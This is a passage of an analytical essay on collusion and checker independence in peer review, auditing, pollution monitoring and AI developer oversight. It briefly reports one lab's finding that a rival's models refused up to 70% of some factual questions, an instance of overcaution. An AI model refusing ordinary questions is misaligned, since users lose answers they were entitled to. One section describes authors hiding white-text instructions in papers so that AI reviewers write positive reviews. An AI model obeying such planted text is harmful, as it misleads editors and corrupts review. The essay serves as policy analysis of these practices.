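Conferences can counter collusion by assigning papers so that no group of authors can review one another's work in a circle. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) shows that finding such an assignment is computationally hard in general, but that one without short circles always exists in some realistic settings. Its method for finding good assignments worked well in practice. Such assignments would stop authors from returning a favour at the same conference, but they could still return it at the next one.

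### Fake referees at Hindawi

At Hindawi, a publisher of online journals, the corruption extended to editors. Many of its journals ran special issues, collections of papers on one topic assembled by an outside guest editor. Some guest editors worked with paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or worthless papers to researchers who need publications. These editors could arrange fake reviews and accept whatever the mill sent. One professor edited special issues of two journals using a former student's name and email account, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*.

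In September 2022 Hindawi and its owner, Wiley, said they would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) lists the signs that the reviews were suspect. Some repeated text from other reviews, some arrived extremely quickly, and a few people wrote a great many. As with Schön's graphs, investigators could see most of these signs only by comparing many documents. They did not have to show that a paper's findings were false, and some of the papers may have been sound.

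The *Wiley statement* (2023) announced about 1,200 more retractions, all from special issues and many involving the same people. By December, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* reports that the total later passed 11,000. Wiley closed four of the journals and told investors it would stop using the Hindawi name.

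Tirole assumes in his model that the principal wants to know the truth. Hindawi charged authors a fee for every article it published, and the blogger deevybee (2023) argued that this weakened the publisher's incentive to keep bad papers out. The retractions eventually damaged Wiley's business, but Hindawi had already collected the fees. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* describes another case of manipulated reviews, outside Hindawi, involving papers published mostly in 2024 and 2025.

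### Hidden instructions to AI referees

Some authors have tried to influence the AI software that referees use instead of the referees themselves. In July 2025 the magazine Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers posted online, by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to write only a positive review. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which a person would overlook but a language model would read.

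A professor at Waseda University in Japan who co-wrote one of the papers defended the instruction as a way to counter lazy referees who used AI against the rules. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author, and a trap could reveal that a referee used AI without it, for instance by asking the model to include an unusual phrase.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, declared such instructions misconduct, even though it barred its referees from writing reviews with AI. It compared the authors to someone offering a bribe to a referee who must not accept it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would treat a favourable review obtained this way as collusion and hold both the author and the referee responsible. The two need not have agreed on anything, since the referee may never have seen the instruction. But the trick works only if the referee passes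 on the model's verdict without properly reading the paper.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

KPMG improved its inspection results using a confidential list, leaked by PCAOB staff, of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). In the 2013 inspections, the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. He testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner at KPMG, told him to be loyal only to the firm and to remember who was paying him.

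The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to change most of the audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague now at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Wada was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked inspection plans, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these clients, but the rules gave it 45 days to finish assembling its files. In that time, senior staff reviewed the files for seven of the banks and suggested revisions. They told colleagues that this was part of a routine programme covering 35 banks.

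KPMG's audits of banks' provisions for bad loans had often drawn criticism. In 2016 the PCAOB's inspectors had no comments on KPMG's work in this area, and they praised two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as especially good. After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits instead and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. The ten were not a random sample, but the contrast strongly suggests that the first results were far too favourable.

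There is no sign that the inspectors who examined the revised files were corrupt. A colleague who did not work on KPMG's inspections had leaked the sample. A more skilled or independent inspection team would not have restored the original papers.

In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits still under way, which gave KPMG much more scope to improve them. Sweet warned one of the partners in charge, who suspected a leak. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating by its auditors on internal training exams, including some for courses the SEC had ordered after finding fault with an earlier KPMG audit.

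After an appeals court narrowed the law on wire fraud in another case, prosecutors in the KPMG case conceded that they had not shown the inspection plans to be "property", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Holder had already served eight months in prison. By March 2024 the courts had thrown out the guilty pleas and the government had dropped its charges against Middendorf and Wada, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Future leakers may therefore have less to fear from prosecution. KPMG also has a simpler safeguard that is likely to last longer. It now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing an opinion, which leaves little time to alter them.

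### The Gujarat experiment

The cases above show how collusion works but not which remedies reduce it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a set of remedies with the help of Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as in company audits and in some proposals for AI developers to hire licensed verifiers.

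The system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly $800. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

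- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

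Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

| | Old system | New system |
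|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

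Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and mostly from their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit tenfold, or cut off their power, but seldom did so for small violations. A few extreme readings account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers found other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

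The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecks.

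Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate rather than the result of unconscious bias. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so they could evidently measure accurately when they had reason to. Financial auditors more often have to judge ambiguous questions, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will fail to repay, which leaves more room for unconscious bias.

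The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive.

### Rotation, random assignment and rechecks elsewhere

Rotation did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The researchers found widespread false reporting when the three-year limit was already in force. A new auditor whom the plant chooses and pays has the same reason to please it as the old one. In the United States, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Moore and colleagues wanted companies to change firms as well, so that a new auditor would have no earlier concessions to defend. In *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, Moore and Bazerman (2012) urged the PCAOB to require companies to change firms, but it never did.

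The evidence on long relationships is mixed. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and did worse audits the longer they worked for a client. But the accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase after long relationships. This may be because new auditors know less about the business, but companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

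Random assignment sacrifices little expertise when any qualified checker can do the job, as in measuring smoke. Referees are harder to interchange. In 2020 Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed a compromise for conferences: limit the chance that any given referee receives any given paper. Using data from past conferences, they found that a limit of 50% preserved over 90% of the best possible match between referees' expertise and the papers. The limit would be a real obstacle to two friends trying to collude, but less of one to a larger ring. If three members all bid for a paper and each had an independent 50% chance of receiving it, at least one would receive it 87.5% of the time. In nuclear weapon design, each laboratory has only one full rival in the country, so there is hardly anyone to choose from.

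Banning inspectors from taking jobs with the firms they inspect involves a similar trade-off. A long ban would have made Wada's leak less rewarding. But the PCAOB recruits experienced auditors, and fewer of them might join if they could not return to the large firms.

Rechecks have also helped outside Gujarat. Duflo and her co-authors cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. But pollution readings are unusually easy to recheck, because a second engineer can use the same equipment at the same spot and compare the numbers. Two honest financial auditors or referees can disagree, so a mismatch between them is weaker evidence of cheating. Paying them to agree could lead them to guess what the second checker will say.

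The second checker needs at least as much skill as the first, and must not want favours from the same people. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the second check came from colleges that never audited this class of plant. Even so, the researchers warned that the improvement might fade over a longer period if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

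## Why do several experts miss the same error?

Several experts may miss the same error because those who suspect it go along with the rest, or because they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. If the cause is a shared assumption, adding experts with the same training helps very little, even if each works alone.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

A panel of journal referees is much weaker if half of the errors are invisible to all of them, even when each referee still catches 30% of errors overall. Five independent referees who each catch 60% of the visible half would together miss 50.5% of all errors. If all errors were equally visible, the panel would miss only about 17% (0.7⁵).

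In general, if a share s of errors is invisible to everyone, and each of n referees independently catches a share d of the others, the panel misses

s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)ⁿ

| Referees | Errors missed if all are equally visible | Errors missed if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 50.0% |

Suppose each of five referees catches 30% of errors, and half of all errors are invisible to everyone in their field. Doubling the panel to ten would catch almost no more errors. Replacing one of the five with an outsider from another field would help more, even if the outsider catches only 20% of errors, provided that the outsider is as likely to catch those invisible errors as any others. The four remaining referees miss 51.3% of errors and the outsider catches a fifth of those, so the panel misses 41%. Without a shared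 blind spot, the same swap would slightly raise the share of missed errors, from 17% to 19% (0.7⁴ × 0.8).

An editor cannot easily tell whether some errors are invisible to every referee or all errors are equally visible, and agreement among the referees can mislead. If half of the errors are invisible, about three of the five referees will report the typical error on their combined list, so the panel will look thorough. If all errors are equally visible, slightly fewer than two will report it, and the panel will look haphazard even though it misses only a third as many errors.

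### Janis and groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory of groupthink in 1971. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress may want agreement so much that they stop examining their decision. Doubters keep quiet, the others take their silence for consent, and self-appointed "mindguards" keep bad news from the group. Janis thought the danger was greater if the group had little contact with outsiders and its leader openly favoured one option.

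*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the cases behind Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis started with four American policy failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he considered well handled. Janis knew how each decision had turned out, and it is easy to find bad habits in a group known to have failed.

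Philip Tetlock and colleagues later used published histories to compare ten decisions more systematically than Janis had. They agreed with him about which of his cases showed groupthink, but found that it was linked to faults in a group's organisation and procedures rather than to how close its members were. Documents released since Janis wrote also suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson worried more about political damage than about harmony among their advisers.

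Laboratory experiments have given the theory little support. Esser reviewed 11 of them, in which researchers had, for example, formed groups of friends or strangers or trained some leaders to be domineering. Close-knit groups did not consistently do worse, and in three studies their members censored themselves less than members of other groups did. Leadership had a more consistent effect. Groups whose leaders pushed a particular solution generally suggested fewer alternatives and used less of the information they had.

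In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced poor decisions by making groups cohesive and threatening their members' self-esteem. According to Esser's summary, however, groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also decided badly. Aldag's critique, *Groupthink* (2022), cites an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of Janis's groupthink theory. Only two held up, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction.

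Pressure to agree is nevertheless real. As Aldag points out, Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will contradict obvious facts to match the rest of a group. The doubtful part of Janis's theory is his claim that closeness among the members causes the trouble. An overseer should therefore worry more about the chair giving an opinion before the reviewers have spoken than about the reviewers liking one another. This is a particular risk at hospital conferences, where residents often present cases to senior doctors on whom their careers depend.

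### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would take almost no part in the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

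The experts could miss the error without anyone suppressing a doubt. A colleague who repeated the calculation with the same assumption would have confirmed the prediction just as confidently in a sealed letter as in a meeting. To catch the error, a checker would have had to ask what evidence supported the assumption. The test exposed the error immediately, but did so by causing an accident that a correct prediction might have prevented.

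Averaging several experts' predictions does not remove an error they share. If n equally accurate experts make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more experts would never raise that number above two.

### Facts that only one person knows

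A group can also miss an error even when its members together know enough to find it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and B and C each had four good points and four bad ones. When every student read all of these points, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

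For another 38 groups, the researchers divided up the information. Each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each read a different two. The four students could have put together the full list by talking, and each knew that the others might have information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Support for A was slightly lower after the discussion than before it. Students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, but everyone had already read most of those points.

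Each student had recorded a preference privately before the discussion, but this evidently did not help the groups, because the private preferences rested on the same incomplete picture of A. Disagreement did not help either. In some groups, Stasser and Titus had distributed the facts so that two students would tend to favour B and two would favour C, and these groups were no more likely to discover that A was better than both.

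Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the experiment with cash rewards for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Jarrett (2009) reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups, which found that groups generally spend most of their time on information everyone already has. Groups did better when the problem had a correct answer than when they had to reach a consensus on a matter of judgement.

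Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member. So before a meeting, it may be more useful to ask reviewers for facts than for verdicts. A hospital could ask the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse each to write down what they saw, and read out all three accounts before anyone offers an explanation.

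### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Many organisations try to prevent premature agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as having someone who truly disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read the views of three other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, B either believed in it or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

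Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere opponent thought more widely. In a follow-up, the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed to a problem. Participants again did better with sincere dissenters than with devil's advocates, whether or not they knew what the devil's advocate really thought.

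In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single dissenter frees others to disagree even if the dissenter is wrong. A reviewer's mistaken objection may therefore still be useful if it encourages a colleague to raise a better one.

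An experiment with 201 employees and managers also found a benefit from real disagreement. Groups of three whose members disagreed from the start were less inclined to look only for information that supported their preferred option. Assigning a devil's advocate was less effective.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of structured criticism in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate attack the plan. The others used dialectic inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The study does not show that either method is better than ordinary discussion, because every group used one of the two.

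These experiments measured how people thought and planned, not whether they caught errors in expert work. They still suggest that someone who needs a critic should look first for a person who already has doubts. Written opinions collected before a meeting can reveal who that is. If nobody has doubts, an appointed critic will probably do more good by making a separate calculation than by arguing for the sake of it, since the result may give the critic a real reason to disagree.

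### Twenty-nine teams with the same data

Another approach, which takes more work, is to give the whole problem to several teams and compare their answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of 2,053 professional footballers. The teams were asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards, which send a player off the pitch, to players with darker skin.

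Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link between skin tone and red cards. The median team estimated that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Estimates ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high, but 26 of the 29 were at most 48% higher, and the two highest were very imprecise.

Teams with more statistical experience disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did, and the methods that colleagues rated highly produced much the same range of results as those they rated less highly. Neither the teams' expertise nor their colleagues' opinions of their methods explained the differences. A journal referee who saw only one of these analyses might well have approved it without learning that an equally respectable analysis gave a different answer.

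Comparing the results exposed one questionable choice. Ten teams had adjusted their estimates for a player's club or league. But the records listed only the player's club and league when the data were collected, while the red cards covered the player's whole career. The leader of one team noticed that this adjustment might explain why some teams had found no link. The teams had already reviewed one another's methods, with an average of about five reviews each, but without seeing the results.

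Some of the disagreement arose because the question was ambiguous. One team might ask whether darker-skinned players received more red cards, and another whether they received more for the same behaviour, which requires a different analysis. Two sociologists later chose the second question, about discrimination, and ran 486 plausible versions of the analysis. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.06 on the odds-ratio scale, compared with 0.45 for the original teams. But they warned that consistent estimates could still be wrong, because the records omitted, among other things, how many minutes each footballer had played. All 29 teams lacked that information, and adding more teams would not have supplied it.

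Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report a much broader test. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 studies. Unanimous support was more likely for experiments than for studies using observational data, which usually leave analysts with more choices.

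The analysts in this project had seen the original papers, so the published results may have influenced them, and they might have agreed less if they had been completely independent. As with the football data, analysts with more expertise did not agree more closely. Anyone relying on a single expert's analysis therefore has reason to ask for a second, even if nobody doubts the first expert's skill. But if the two differ, counting how many other experts prefer each will not show which is right.

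### Choosing a different kind of checker

Blind first opinions, which people write down before they hear anyone else's, help when someone has a doubt they would not raise in a meeting. In a reanalysis of Janis's cases cited by Esser, Clark McCauley concluded that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had agreed in public without being persuaded. Private written opinions might have exposed their doubts. McCauley thought the members in Janis's other cases had sincerely come to believe in the decision. In those cases, written opinions would have helped only if the leader had collected them before the members were persuaded.

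Rivals are most useful when they work by different methods and can settle arguments with evidence, as the two weapons laboratories often could while they were still testing weapons. A rival who uses the same data and assumptions may only confirm the other's mistake. If the two sides disagree and cannot find out who is right, a layperson has two confident opinions and a reason to suspect both of self-interest.

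Outsiders from other fields are most likely to help when they find something insiders can check. Sandia's staff, for example, could check the mathematical error the British outsider found. An outsider's impression that a surgeon operated too soon is much harder to check, and the surgeon's colleagues may dismiss it whether or not it is right.

Outsiders also raise more mistaken objections, because they do not know what the field has already ruled out. Suppose an outsider raises 20 objections, one of which identifies a serious error. If insiders can check each objection in an hour, they can find the error within 20 hours, which is probably worth the time. If each check takes a month, they are likely to ignore the whole list and miss the error.

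## What do these cases imply for the oversight of AI developers?

The cases favour letting outside checkers choose what they examine and preventing the people they check from replacing them for being strict. Few checkers with this independence examine the companies that build advanced AI. Outsiders test some models before release, but mostly at the developer's invitation. The only US state that will require yearly outside audits of these companies lets each one hire its own auditor. Some lessons from medicine, accounting and weapons design apply poorly to AI, because there are few leading AI companies and the worst harms are too rare to yield useful statistics.

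### What outsiders cannot check

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its customers can often tell whether an answer was useful, but not whether the company searched hard enough for dangerous behaviour before releasing the model. The safety of a model is therefore a credence good, and many of the people at risk are not customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how much outsiders still cannot see. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, tests of its public products reveal little about that model. When a developer publishes test results, outsiders often cannot learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some reports released with new models mention outside evaluators without naming them. Outsiders also depend largely on developers to report their own accidents.

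Some of this secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be useful to people who want to do harm, as would a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a company that decides what to disclose can also mislead. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, quotes an expert report on AI policy in California that concluded "transparency alone is insufficient". The experts cited the tobacco companies, which had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

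### Inspection

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine confidential information, check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers decide what is safe. Auditors would need access to staff, the inside of models, training records, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

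The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 in the near term for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

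To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that developers cannot choose a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, and a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

Practice fell far short of this in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users, and even those with more access depended on the developer's goodwill. They usually tested a model once, although companies often changed their systems afterwards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out one of the few reviews that reached level 1 when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found safety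 problems that the developers then fixed. This testing evidently added to the developers' own checks, but nobody knows what share of the problems it found.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI, which could gain work if governments required audits. The history of financial auditing still supports the paper's main recommendations. Deloitte could give Arthur Andersen a favourable opinion partly because the rules kept the Enron audits out of its sample. Similarly, a developer that decides which model, tests and incidents an evaluator may see can get a favourable assessment even from an honest evaluator.

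So far, the law requires little outside review. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to use them. New York's governor signed a law in December 2025 that required yearly independent audits, then signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

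The European Union has a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signatories are exempt if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

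| | Outside review | Who chooses the checker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None required, but developers must disclose any | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | None required, but developers must disclose any | Developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yearly audit of compliance | Developer | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| EU code | Evaluation of models, with two exemptions | Developer | Voluntary; enforcement of the AI Act's rules for these models due from August 2026 |
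| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Yearly audit of compliance, and continuing assessment of the largest developers | Developer, from licensed verifiers for the continuing assessment | Bill before House committees in September 2026 |

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law's requirements, which include obeying a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. A company with a vague or undemanding framework could therefore pass. The audit firms' peer reviews had the same weakness. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article supporting stricter rules, favors something closer to a crash test of the product than an audit of whether the company has kept its commitments.

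### Who chooses and pays the checker

Some scholars want governments to license private verifiers, which would compete to check AI developers. In the main proposals, the government sets the outcome it wants, and the verifiers work out how to test for it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets". She wrote *Regulatory Markets* with Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would oversee. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

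Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Fathom adds that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill along these lines, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee that September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to a Commerce Department official and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The official would receive the findings before the developer could dispute them, which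 is an improvement on the PCAOB's confidential drafts.

The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay on the Institute for Law and AI's website, objects that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes a similar point from the auditing literature, which finds that auditors tend to be lenient with clients who select them so that they will be selected again. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence, although it changed more than who chose the auditor.

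The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, tries to limit the conflict of interest. It bars the developer and its reviewer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. These rules prevent a crude bribe, but a developer can still hire a different reviewer the next year, as audit firms often did after a bad peer review.

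The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. But the threat is weak if few lenient reports are discovered. If a licence is worth $50 million and a lenient report has a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1 million, which a large contract could easily outweigh. If officials had someone else repeat a fifth of the assessments, and this always exposed leniency, the expected loss would be at least $10 million. The bill would let officials order new assessments to check earlier findings, but would not require them to recheck any particular share.

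It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to do the work. But verifiers would then have less to fear from lawsuits than Andersen's auditors, who could expect investors to sue them.

The main reply to the objection is that governments have too few experts to do the job themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that most governments struggle to hire and keep such people, and they favour private auditors under public supervision. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms handle most audits of security and governance. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They compare who does the auditing in nine industries, but do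 not measure how well it works.

A shortage of government experts is a good reason to use private verifiers, but not to let developers choose them. A public body could select a private verifier and pay it from a compulsory fee on developers, like the fee the PCAOB collects from listed companies. Officials would need enough expertise to tell whether a verifier was competent, but much less than they would need to examine every model themselves.

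An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supporting the bill noted that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of its 737 MAX as a warning about regulators who leave too much certification to the manufacturer.

The essay on hiring referees proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have reason to look closely. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see how their customers govern AI systems or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. The cyberattack insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason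 to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. Insurance might work better alongside inspection, since insurers could use the inspectors' findings to set prices.

### Tests by rival companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both companies published their findings that August.

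Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. It also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better in most respects. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. The companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

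Both companies thus published criticism of a competitor, along with some praise. Competing audit firms also gave harsher reviews than other reviewers did, and Los Alamos exposed the flaw in Livermore's X-ray laser. A rival has expertise that a government may lack, and it has no reason to protect the other company's product.

OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each other at the same time, which the accountants' trade association had forbidden audit firms to do. Each could have gone easy on the other, expecting the same in return. The published criticisms suggest they did not, but two friendly companies might find leniency harder to resist if a bad review could delay a profitable release.

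The weapons laboratories also review each other's designs in more depth than the AI companies reviewed each other's models. The companies tested finished products from outside, without examining each other's training, unreleased models or incident records. They would probably be reluctant to share this information with a competitor, because it could help the competitor build a better model. By contrast, the government owns both laboratories' designs and can order the laboratories to cooperate.

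Rivals may also miss the same problems. AI companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and use similar training methods, so a rival may notice that a model did badly on a familiar test but miss that both companies rely on the wrong test.

### Publishing incidents

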